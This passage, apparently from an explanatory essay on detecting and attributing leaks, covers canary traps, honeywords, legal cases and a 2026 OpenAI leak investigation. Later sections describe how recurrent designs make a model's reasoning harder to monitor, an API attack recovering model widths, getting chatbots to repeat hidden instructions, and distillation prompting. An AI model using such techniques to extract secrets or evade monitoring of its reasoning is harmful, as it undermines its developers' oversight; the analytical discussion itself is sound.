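Each service gets all the real records and about half the fakes. With six services, one in 32 of the fakes that a service holds went to no other service. Zhang and colleagues simulated leaks with 20,000 fakes and found that if 5 per cent of the data leaked, the system identified the leakers with more than 99.99 per cent accuracy. If a single service leaked 5 per cent of its 10,000 fakes, about 16 of the 500 leaked fakes would be unique to that service and so would identify it. The chance that none would be unique is around 1 in 8 million.

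Accuracy falls quickly as the number of services grows. With nine services, only one fake in 256 is unique to its holder, so 500 leaked fakes would include about two unique ones, with a 14 per cent chance of including none. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate that nine services would need about 200,000 fakes.

To catch colluders, AuditShare checks whether the leaked fakes are split evenly between those that a given service received and those that it didn't. If a service took no part, the leakers couldn't have known which fakes it held, so the split should be about half and half. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 in 11.5 per cent of cases, which is above the default limit of 5 per cent, so that split wouldn't count as evidence of guilt. A real user should set a much stricter limit than the default, because the system may make up to 32 such comparisons for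 each of six services, and an innocent service could easily fail one.

Zhang and colleagues' figure of 99.99 per cent is also calculated from how rarely such a split would occur if the service were innocent, so it isn't the probability that an accused service is guilty. The system requires at least twice as many fakes as real records, so at least half of what each service receives is false, which burdens honest recipients.

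### Decoy passwords and false alarms

Websites can find out that someone has stolen their password file by storing false passwords, called honeywords, alongside each user's real one. The user has no reason to type a honeyword, so a login attempt with one suggests that whoever typed it has seen the file.

The difficulty is that a honeyword has to look like something a person would choose, which also makes it easier to guess. Wang and Reiter, in *Bernoulli Honeywords* (2024), cite one of the best earlier methods, under which someone who had never seen the file had a better than 6 per cent chance of hitting a honeyword within 100 guesses. They propose making every possible password a honeyword with a small fixed probability p, independently of all the others, and storing the result in a compact form. The chance that ℓ different wrong guesses on one account set off a false alarm is then

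1 − (1 − p)^ℓ

This doesn't depend on what the guesser knows about the user. If p is 1 in 100 million, someone who makes a million guesses on each of ten accounts has about a 9.5 per cent chance of causing a false alarm. The lab's lottery for its decoy discount and the canary strings that AI developers put in data work for the same reason.

A low false-alarm rate makes real thefts harder to detect. Wang and Reiter limited the chance of a false alarm to 10 per cent for each four-month guessing campaign. In simulations based on a set of weak passwords, a careful thief could get into about 20 per cent of accounts before the site had a 50 per cent chance of detecting the theft. That share fell to 6.4 per cent when the site banned the most easily guessed passwords. With two sets of stronger passwords, the site was almost certain to detect the thief at the first account entered.

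Organisations ignore warnings they don't trust, so it is important to quantify false alarms. Wang and Reiter describe an earlier study, Tripwire, in which researchers opened decoy accounts at many websites and found 18 apparent break-ins. The researchers told the affected sites, but only a third replied. One said it would make users reset their passwords, but none told its users about the apparent break-in.

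A lab could put a fake access key in an internal forum like the one a hacker read at OpenAI in 2023. Nobody would guess a long random key, so any attempt to use it would show that someone had seen the forum or a copy of it, but not whether an employee passed the key on or an intruder found it.

### Rippling's empty Slack channel

In 2025 Rippling, an HR software company, planted a decoy with the people it thought were receiving its secrets. According to FindLaw, a reporter writing about Deel, a competitor, contacted Rippling in February and had some of its internal Slack messages. Rippling checked who had been searching for the relevant terms and found that an employee in Dublin had done so suspiciously often. Rippling says he searched for "Deel" an average of 23 times a day over four months.

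Rippling's employee in Dublin might just have been interested in Deel, a competitor, or hoping for a job there. To test whether he was passing information to Deel, Rippling's general counsel wrote to three of Deel's leaders about a Slack channel called "d-defectors", implying that it contained messages they would want to see. According to Entrepreneur, the channel was empty and had never been used. Rippling says that the employee then went looking for it.

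The design ruled out ordinary curiosity about Deel as the reason for the search, because nobody at work would have had a reason to mention the channel and its name is hard to guess. An intrusion also became much less likely as the only way Deel had obtained the messages, since Deel seems to have passed the name to a particular employee. The design couldn't rule out that someone at Rippling who knew about the trap had told him the name, or that someone else had used his account. Because all three leaders were told the same name, the search didn't show which of them had passed it on. Giving each leader a different name might have shown this, if they didn't compare letters.

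Rippling sued Deel in California on 17 March 2025, as GPA reported, and Deel denied any legal wrongdoing. The employee, Keith O'Brien, then said in an affidavit to an Irish court that Deel had paid him to disclose Rippling's confidential information, according to Fortune (2025). The affidavit is stronger evidence of a leak than the search for the channel, though O'Brien was accused of spying. Rippling amended its complaint in June to draw on the affidavit, Nearshore Americas reports. The complaint's claims about Deel's leaders are allegations, not court findings.

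### Vardy v Rooney

An English libel case shows in more detail what a trap can and can't prove. Coleen Rooney and Rebekah Vardy are media personalities married to former England footballers. Rooney had a private Instagram account with more than 300 followers, and The Sun newspaper kept publishing what she posted there. In April 2019 she hid her stories from every follower except Vardy's account and posted a false one about looking into ways to choose a baby's sex. The Sun published it four months later. She then set the trap again and posted more than 50 stories, some mundane and some invented. One of them, about a flooded basement, appeared in The Sun in October. The next day she said publicly that the leaks had come from "Rebekah Vardy's account".

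Vardy denied leaking anything and sued. She lost in July 2022, when the judge in *Vardy v Rooney* found the accusation substantially true (Steyn 2022).

The design ruled out Rooney's other followers, as long as she had hidden the stories from them. She failed to do this at least once, when she accepted a new follower and forgot to block them before posting. A few days later, three accounts saw another story. Rooney said she had worried that two followers who were going to a barbecue at Vardy's house would discover they were blocked. But the judge found convincing evidence that only Vardy's account could have seen the story about choosing a baby's sex.

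#### An account is not a person

Vardy's agent, Caroline Watt, also used the account. Vardy accepted that Watt might have passed on Rooney's posts, but denied knowing about or approving it. The trap couldn't test her denial, because both women saw the same version.

Steyn relied mainly on messages between Vardy and Watt. Six days after the false story, Watt complained to Vardy that Rooney's post about "genetic selection" had got no press. Vardy wondered whether Rooney was "trying to find out if anyone will leak it". In other messages, Vardy gave Watt a story about another footballer and said she wanted to be paid for it. Steyn concluded that Watt had probably passed the information to The Sun, and that Vardy had known about it, condoned it and taken an active part.

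Vardy's suspicion may also explain why The Sun didn't publish the first story for four months. A leaker who suspects a trap may wait or stop leaking, so a suspect isn't cleared just because the planted information doesn't leak.

#### A false match

Rooney originally said that three planted stories reached The Sun, the third about a return to television. She had posted that she was making work decisions and that it might be time for Australia, which viewers could take as a reference to a reality show filmed there. Three days later The Sun reported she was in talks to join *Strictly*, a different programme. The journalist gave unchallenged evidence that Vardy wasn't his source, and Rooney withdrew the claim.

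This plant was vague, and a newspaper could easily have learned from someone else that a celebrity was thinking of working in television. Rooney had more than 50 stories to compare with everything The Sun printed about her, so she was quite likely to find at least one coincidence. The flooded basement was much better evidence because it had never happened, so The Sun couldn't have learned about it from a builder.

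Steyn was stricter about a story that Rooney hadn't controlled. The Sun had published details from posts about a weekend away, in a story by a journalist with strong links to Vardy and Watt. But all of Rooney's followers could see the posts, and her husband's cousin had shared them with about 800 followers. Steyn thought there was a significant possibility that Watt was the source, but did not consider it safe to conclude that she probably was.

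#### The missing messages

Much of the conversation between Vardy and Watt had disappeared. Vardy said she lost the original chat when her laptop crashed while she was sending it to her lawyers. Rooney's computer expert said this was impossible, because uploading an exported file doesn't affect the chat it came from. Vardy's own expert found her explanation surprising but wouldn't say that she had probably deleted the messages. Vardy had also disposed of the laptop after being told to keep everything. Watt said she had accidentally dropped her phone into the sea when a wave hit her boat, in the same month that a court ordered an inspection of the phone.

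Steyn found each explanation improbable, and the combination more so. If each loss had a 1 in 50 chance of happening by accident, and the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 1 in 2,500. That isn't the probability that the losses were accidental, because it's also rare for two people to destroy evidence deliberately. But two people who wanted to hide a conversation would have to destroy both copies, so losing both is far more likely if they were hiding one than if they weren't.

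Steyn decided that both losses were probably deliberate. She inferred that the missing data would have supported Rooney's case, including on the two planted stories, according to the High Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Rebekah Vardy -v- Coleen Rooney* (2022). People sometimes delete messages to hide something else, so this inference would have been much weaker without the trap and the surviving messages.

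### What planting costs

Employees may believe a decoy and act on it. A salesperson who reads the lab's false price plan may tell a customer to wait for the discount, and an engineer may spend a week preparing for the change. The lab can warn the people most likely to act on the decoy, but then more people know about the trap, and one of them may be the leaker. Varying only the wording between copies avoids this problem, but differences in wording are the easiest to lose in a paraphrase.

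Some decoy documents send an alert when someone opens them. Schneier (2011), in *Fake Documents that Alarm if Opened*, quotes an article about such software at the US Department of Defense, including a warning that authorised staff would open the fakes by mistake or act on the false information in them. Schneier was more concerned that a leaker could easily avoid the alarm by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Even if a document needs a connection to open, an authorised reader can photograph the screen.

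Traps also damage trust, particularly once staff discover them. If staff learn that a memo came in 200 versions, some will start comparing copies, which makes the next trap less likely to work. Others may doubt a real deadline. A wrong public accusation does much more harm. The court found against Vardy, but Steyn said that nothing justified the vile abuse she had received from the public. Steyn also rejected Rooney's alternative defence, that publishing the accusation was in the public interest, in particular because Rooney had given Vardy no chance to respond.

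The most serious risk is implicating an innocent person. A canary trap identifies which copy leaked, but the person who received that copy may not have leaked it. A colleague could have photographed it on a desk, or an intruder could have read it in a mailbox. Someone on the security team who knew which version went to whom could even leak an enemy's copy to frame them. To prevent this, the lab can have software assign the versions at random and an outside lawyer keep the list sealed until a copy surfaces.

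If a leaked memo points to one of the 200 employees, the lab can also repeat the test by sending another memo with the versions reshuffled. Someone who was identified only because the leaker altered a few words has about a 1 in 200 chance of being identified again. But if an intruder is reading that person's email, the second memo will probably point to the same innocent person.

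## Leak investigations at AI companies

An AI company that has not planted traceable information in advance has to trace a leak back from whatever surfaced. OpenAI did this in autumn 2026, after a news article described part of the design of its model Astra, and a month later it dismissed three safety researchers. It has published its conclusions but very little of its evidence.

### The Astra article

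The first sign was The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI had not yet released the model. It reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but meant the model would reveal less of its "thinking".

A language model passes text through a fixed stack of processing layers. When a problem needs more steps than the stack allows, the model writes out interim results in ordinary language. People can read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains how a technique called recurrence lets a model do more processing before it writes anything down. In a four-layer model, for example, designers can send the work through layers 2 and 3 three times before it reaches layer 4, for a total of eight layers of processing. Nobody yet knows how to read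 what happens during that processing.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" in a post on X, though he warned of an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. He said Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth (GPT-4 is a 2023 OpenAI model). Astral Codex Ten takes him to mean that the loops did no more harm than a modest number of extra ordinary layers would have. So he seems to have disputed the article's interpretation of the technique more than whether Astra used it. OpenAI wrote that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model, according to Mint's *Caution*.

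A confused article can still come from a leak, because the source may have only half understood the design, or the reporter may have misunderstood a source who knew it well. But the mistakes in Cartmill's story and Raper's column helped to show that neither man had a source inside the Manhattan Project. OpenAI hasn't explained which parts of the Astra article were wrong, so nobody outside the company can use its mistakes to judge whether it came from a leak.

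### The investigation and the dismissals

Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. In September the company's security investigators called in Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and some others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. They wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

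The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three researchers into simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). On 9 October its research leaders added that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The Indian Express (2026) printed their statement in full.

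All three researchers deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled, and they give different accounts of what it told them in person:

- Korbak says managers told him he was losing his job because of the way he communicated with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face hack. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models.
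- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier and it hadn't done so. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it immediately and told nobody what was in it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

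The three fired safety researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety bodies on 8 October, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied being the source of The Information's article, Khushi reported. They also said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press (2026). They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

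Greenblatt told the Journal that he was not the source of any leak of confidential information to The Information and never shares such information with reporters. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* reports a broader denial, that he hadn't received any sensitive information from Korbak or Balesni.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the three dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and gave him until 13 November to answer (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that the assessors can't use the company's Slack and that OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. The three researchers said these terms would make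 it easy for OpenAI to hide things. None of this has added evidence about what the three did.

### Testing the published evidence

In its published statements, OpenAI accuses the three of breaking its rules on handling information. It does not accuse them of being the source of the Astra article, directly or through Greenblatt, although the investigation began with that article.

Either could be true without the other. An employee who told Greenblatt a design secret he wasn't authorised to know would have leaked it, even if Greenblatt told no one and The Information learned about Astra from someone else. An employee could also break a rule about messaging apps without discussing anything secret.

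An accusation against an employee is harder to support if the story passed through a middleman, because investigators have to be right about both steps. Suppose they are 50 per cent sure that an outside contact gave a reporter the story, and 50 per cent sure that, if he did, he got it from one of three employees. The chance that the story came from one of the three through him is then 25 per cent, or about 8 per cent for each employee if nothing distinguishes them.

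#### Contact with an outside evaluator

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which had contracted Greenblatt to help it go through the logs of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. Anyone doing Korbak's job would have been in touch with Greenblatt, whether or not they were leaking, so the contact has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same contact would be much stronger evidence of leaking if the employee's work had nothing to do with METR or Redwood.

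Balesni's contact with Greenblatt also had an innocent explanation. Over the summer Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sending it. OpenAI can check this by comparing the version he sent with its internal documents and with the article. If the article has details about Astra that the proposal lacks, they came from somewhere else. The same odd mistake in both would be strong evidence of a connection.

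The OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company hadn't approved Signal, but that its use wasn't the sole reason for the dismissals. Using the app may show that someone broke a rule, but it is weak evidence that they leaked information for the article. A leaker would avoid the company's Slack, and so would many people who already use Signal for everything else.

#### Disappearing messages

Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the pair's use of disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, investigators can infer almost nothing from an employee's use of it.

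Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 per cent of leakers would turn the setting on, that 60 per cent of innocent employees in the same position would too, and that the prior probability that an employee is a leaker is 2 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and finding the setting on raises the probability to 3 per cent. If only 10 per cent of innocent employees used the setting, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to about 16 per cent. OpenAI could estimate how many innocent employees use it by asking a random sample of its researchers how they set up their chats with people outside the company. It might already have a rough comparison from the other people its investigators called in.

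It would also help to know when each person turned on disappearing messages, and in which chats. Someone who has used them for years with everyone, including family, has given investigators no reason for suspicion. It is much more suspicious if someone turned them on for one contact the day after the company announced an investigation. In Signal, either person in a chat can start the timer for both, so investigators should also find out who started it.

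In *Vardy v Rooney* the judge drew conclusions from missing messages, but those messages disappeared after the dispute had begun. An automatic timer deletes messages regardless of their content, without anyone deciding what to hide. Some of the deleted messages might have cleared the sender, but the researchers can't now use them to show that they discussed nothing confidential.

#### Access shared by many people

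OpenAI hasn't revealed how many people knew about Astra's design. They would include those who built and tested the model and prepared it for release, and their number was probably near its peak when the article appeared, days before the launch. Balesni had posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in a Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. The channel's membership shows who was taking part in the argument about opaque designs, but not who knew how Astra worked.

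The general idea was also public. Geiping and colleagues had published a paper on a "recurrent depth approach" to reasoning in 2025, and workers at AI companies spent the summer of 2026 discussing efforts to build more opaque models. Reporters don't normally print guesses as news, so the article probably had at least one source for Astra's use of the technique. But a reporter who already knew the idea could have worked out most of the story from a few hints, from people who wouldn't have thought they were leaking.

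After 1 September, knowing about the technique was no evidence of access. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 5 September outside safety researchers were saying that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) was asking OpenAI about "recurrent depth". If an investigator found the term in a message from mid-September, the sender could have learned it from the news.

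#### The executive's email

Mail systems can log each message someone opens, so OpenAI may be able to tell whether Wang opened one sensitive email or many. A log can't show why she opened it or whether she told anyone what was in it. If she did report it straight away, that counts slightly in her favour, because someone stealing information would be less likely to draw attention to it.

OpenAI said it had no problem with the access, which makes its position harder to understand. It may object to something she did with the information, but it hasn't said what. Nothing public links her to the Astra article. Although OpenAI dismissed her at the same hour as Korbak and Balesni, a Signal setting on a colleague's phone isn't evidence against her.

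#### Motive

All three researchers had publicly expressed alarm about where AI development was heading. Those views don't favour either explanation, because they may have given the researchers a reason to leak and OpenAI a reason to want them gone. According to thezvi, most people outside OpenAI who discussed the dismissals believed the researchers, as one would expect given the company's track record. That record is a fair reason to start out doubting OpenAI's explanation, but it doesn't show what was in the chats.

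#### What a reader can conclude

The published facts mostly describe things that innocent people in these jobs would also have done. They don't identify the source of the Astra article or rule anyone out. They are somewhat better evidence that one or more of the three broke a company rule, but it is hard to judge how serious that would be without seeing the rule.

OpenAI may have better evidence than the letter describes. It claims to have found more, and employers often have legal reasons to keep such details private. A company with strong evidence would probably make this claim, so it counts for a little, but a company with weak evidence could easily make it too.

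### OpenAI's dismissals in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two were accused of leaking. The article included no response from Izmailov.

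Information had been leaking from OpenAI for months before it fired two researchers over alleged leaks. In November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman and then reinstated him, the press reported claims about a secret model called Q*. By mid-January 2024 OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" to analyse unusual activity, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. Nobody has shown publicly that either researcher had anything to do with the Q* stories.

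Aschenbrenner gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024. He said he had written a brainstorming document about safety and security, checked it for anything sensitive, and shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was already public, because OpenAI had announced the superalignment team in July 2023 with a four-year timetable.

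If that is accurate, attribution was easy because he agreed that he had sent the document, and the dispute was about whether it contained a secret. Anyone could have added four years to 2023, so the guess probability for the date was high. But the document would also have shown an outsider that people inside OpenAI were really planning around that date, which a press release doesn't prove.

Aschenbrenner believes he lost his job for other reasons. *openai 8 the right to warn* summarises his account, with the caveat that it is only his side of the story. He says he had refused to sign the staff letter calling on the board to resign and had written a memo about what he considered OpenAI's terrible cybersecurity. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

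### File uploads at Google

According to the US Justice Department, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential material about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022. He continued for about a year and took more than 2,000 pages. He copied the text into a notes app on his work laptop, saved it as PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

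Google noticed some later uploads in December 2023 and questioned Ding. He told an investigator that he had wanted the files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. Later that month, Google learned that he had spoken at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of a Chinese AI start-up. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Google also checked its security camera footage, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at an office entrance while Ding was in China.

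The investor talk was weak evidence of theft by itself, because an engineer can start a company, and even hide it from his employer, without taking any files. But it was a good reason to check records that Google already had. Those records showed dates, file names and an account, so the investigators didn't need to infer anything from the engineer's contacts or opinions.

Ding pleaded not guilty, but in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Neither offence requires proof that anyone else received the files, so the conviction doesn't show how much of the material reached other people.

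Google recorded the first uploads more than a year before anyone looked at the records. The FBI's records of Hanssen's computer searches had similarly gone unread.

### Meta's dismissals in 2025

In February 2025 Meta told The Verge that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. A series of press reports about internal meetings and unannounced plans had indicated that information was leaking. Meta didn't name the employees or publish its evidence, so outsiders can't check whether any of them was innocent.

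If the whole company can watch a meeting, the list of people with access includes nearly every employee and barely narrows the search for the leaker. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a record of a message to a reporter.

The 20 dismissals at Meta help in setting a prior probability that any given employee is a leaker. Meta had about 74,000 employees at the end of 2024, so it dismissed about 1 in 3,700 of them for leaking in that round. The true share of leakers was probably higher, because some would have escaped detection, but even ten times that share would be under 0.3 per cent. An investigator who assumes a 2 per cent chance that a randomly chosen employee is a leaker is probably starting far too high.

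### Bets on AI companies' plans

A prediction market lets people bet on an event by buying shares that pay one dollar if it happens. The price of a share therefore shows roughly how likely traders think the event is. People bet on when AI companies will release models and who will lead the companies, so an employee who knows a launch date can make money by betting on it.

In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI didn't disclose the employee's name or the trades, so there is no public evidence to assess. Betting on confidential information may move the market price and so hint at the information to others, even though the bet itself isn't a leak.

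Each Polymarket account is a digital wallet. Anyone can see its trades, but its owner is usually anonymous. Analysts look for new wallets that place one large, correct bet shortly before an event and then stop trading. The analytics firm Unusual Whales told WIRED that 13 wallets with no trading history had bet more than $300,000 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser.

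That pattern is suspicious, but the 13 wallets aren't 13 independent signs of a leak. One person may have split a bet between several wallets, or some owners may have copied a trade they saw. A few may have noticed public traces of the launch, as people did with Apple's website.

The purchase price is a good guide to how strongly a winning bet suggests inside knowledge. In a well-informed market, people without inside knowledge win about 5 per cent of the bets they make at 5 cents. The table shows an invented example in which 1,000 new wallets each place one large bet. Insiders own 20 of the wallets and win 95 per cent of the time.

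| Price paid | Winning wallets owned by insiders | Other winning wallets | Chance that a winner is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 19 | 294 | 6% |
| 5 cents | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 1 cent | 19 | 10 | 66% |

At 30 cents, therefore, 94 per cent of the winning wallets would belong to people who had no inside knowledge, and even at 5 cents most of them would. A second win would be much better evidence of inside knowledge, as with the accounts that predict product launches, but someone who knew only one secret may never bet again.

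An analyst who correctly flags a wallet still has to identify its owner. The exchange that funded it may know who that is, and a court or regulator may be able to compel the exchange to disclose the name, but an employer usually can't. If the owner is a friend or relative of an employee, there probably was a leak, but the employee's own accounts would show no evidence of it.

### What files record and conversations don't

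Google could show what Ding uploaded and when, but as far as is publicly known, OpenAI had to rely on contacts, a phone setting and whatever messages remained.

The lack of a record of conversations makes it harder to clear innocent employees as well as to catch leakers. Suppose investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that an employee leaked, and that a leaker would be equally likely to copy a file or to talk. They search the file logs, which would reveal nine out of ten people who copied anything, and find nothing. If copying were the only way to leak, the probability that she leaked would fall to about 1 per cent. Because she might have talked, it falls only to about 6 per cent, and nearly all of that is the possibility of a conversation, which no log can rule out. These numbers are invented, but any company that worries mainly about know-how will have the same difficulty.

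Investigators who can't find a record of the leak tend to look instead at who knew whom, who used which app and who disagreed with management. Those facts are easy to collect, but they also apply to many innocent people. Court cases give too favourable an impression of leak investigations, because prosecutors seldom bring a case without evidence like Ding's uploads. Disputes about conversations more often end in the employee's dismissal, and the company doesn't have to show its evidence to anyone outside.

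## What a model's answers reveal

Outsiders can learn an AI company's secrets by studying the product it sells, even if nobody copies a file or talks to a friend at a rival. The lab's table of explanations for the rival's price offer listed this under "other routes". A model's answers can also show what data it was trained on, which helps a company that suspects a rival of using the company's stolen files or its model's outputs.

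### Working out a design from the interface

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it computes h numbers that summarise the text so far, then multiplies them by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary might have 100,000 tokens, while h is only a few thousand. Companies often keep h, the model's width, secret because it roughly indicates the model's size.

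An outsider who can obtain full lists of scores can work out h. Each list has 100,000 entries, all computed from the same h numbers, so at most h lists can be independent of one another. If h were 2, every list after the first two would normally be a weighted sum of those two. The outsider collects several thousand lists, using a different prompt for each, and counts how many are independent.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by a team led by Nicholas Carlini, describes an attack that used models' answers to recover hidden design facts. For under $20, the team recovered the final matrix of each of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates. This also revealed the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Anyone who had quoted those widths beforehand would have seemed to have a source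 at OpenAI. When an outsider seems to know a design fact, a company should check whether its own engineers can get it through the public interface before looking for a leaker.

More recent attempts have targeted the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Rivals want it because it shows the steps as well as the result, and companies try to hide some or all of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese lab DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such text may be useful for training another model, but it is poor evidence of how Claude originally reached the answer.

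Outsiders can also learn something from missing reasoning. Safety researchers could see from Astra's outputs alone that it showed less of its reasoning, but they couldn't determine which technique caused the change.

Most chat products also put hidden instructions before the user's question, such as the product's name, tools and rules. Users sometimes get a model to repeat them. If the instructions mention an unannounced feature, the product itself reveals the secret and there is no leaker to find. The company can check this in minutes by comparing the text a user posted with the real instructions. An outsider can't do that, but can ask for the instructions again in several new conversations. Real instructions should come back nearly word for word, whereas made-up ones usually vary. This check isn't conclusive, because a model can give the same false answer every time.

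### When a chatbot announces a product

Some users ask a chatbot about its maker's next product and post the answer as a leak. Such answers are weak evidence because a language model produces a likely continuation of the conversation, and the likely reply to "When is the next version coming out?" is a date, whether or not the date has any basis.

Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 1 per cent chance that the lab's chatbot has the real launch plan in its instructions or training data. It names a specific month 60 per cent of the time if it has the plan and 40 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an answer that names a specific month raises the probability that the chatbot had the plan from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

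The lab's security team knows the real launch month, so it can check a chatbot's answers against it. Suppose a chatbot with the launch plan names the right month half the time, and one without it does so 5 per cent of the time. A correct answer then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability that the chatbot has the plan from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. But if 1,000 users ask a chatbot without the plan and post its answers, about 50 will get the right month, and people will remember those posts after the launch. The team should ask the chatbot the same question a few hundred times itself and see whether the right month comes up more often than the others.

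A chatbot that gives a rumoured date may have found it by searching the web. In that case, the lab has to find out where the rumour started, because the chatbot only repeated what was already published.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Suppose the lab thinks a rival trained a model on 10,000 of the lab's confidential support conversations. A membership test tries to establish this from the model's behaviour. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, set out the basic problem of telling, by querying a model, whether a given record was in its training data. They trained a second model to recognise how the first responds differently to data it has seen, and tested this on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, where learning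 that somebody's record is included reveals something private.

The simplest test uses the model's loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to a text. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so texts with a lower loss are on average more likely to have been in that data (*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, 2021). The tester picks a threshold and classifies any text with a loss below it as training data.

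A model can have a low loss on a text simply because the text is ordinary. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Secret Sharer* that any decent English model should assign a lower loss to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Support conversations are full of stock sentences, so a model might have a low loss on them without having trained on them.

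#### Why the false-alarm rate is unknown

To use a match as evidence, the lab needs to know how often the test would produce one if the rival had not used the conversations. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that for most tests nobody can find this out. The direct method would be to retrain the rival's model many times without the conversations and count the false matches. But an outsider doesn't know what else was in the training data, and retraining a large model even once is far too expensive.

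Comparing the model's loss on the 10,000 conversations with its loss on conversations written after the rival finished training can mislead the lab. The rival can't have used the newer conversations, but they also mention newer products and problems, which would raise the model's loss even if it had trained on neither set. A difference in loss may therefore reflect only the age of the text. Averaging over all 10,000 conversations removes random variation but leaves this bias in place, so the lab would end up more confident of a wrong answer.

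Even when researchers know the training data, the tests are not very accurate on language models. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried one of the strongest methods on models of up to a billion parameters, which they had trained themselves. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would identify the training text less than 70 per cent of the time in realistic settings, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The method also requires many reference models for comparison, which few outsiders could train at the size of a leading commercial model.

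Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence instead. The owner can put random canaries in the data beforehand, watermark the data, or get the model to reproduce long passages from the data. Reproduction is convincing because, as with a copied document, a long match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Canaries require planning, but they let the owner calculate the false-alarm rate exactly.

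### Canary strings and exposure

A canary string is a unique piece of random text that the owner puts in a dataset, such as "The random number is 281265017". The nine digits are one of a billion possible combinations. A model trained on the data should assign the real canary a higher probability than most of the alternatives.

Carlini and colleagues measure this by sorting all the possible strings from most to least probable according to the model and finding the real canary's place in the list, its rank. Its exposure is then

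exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

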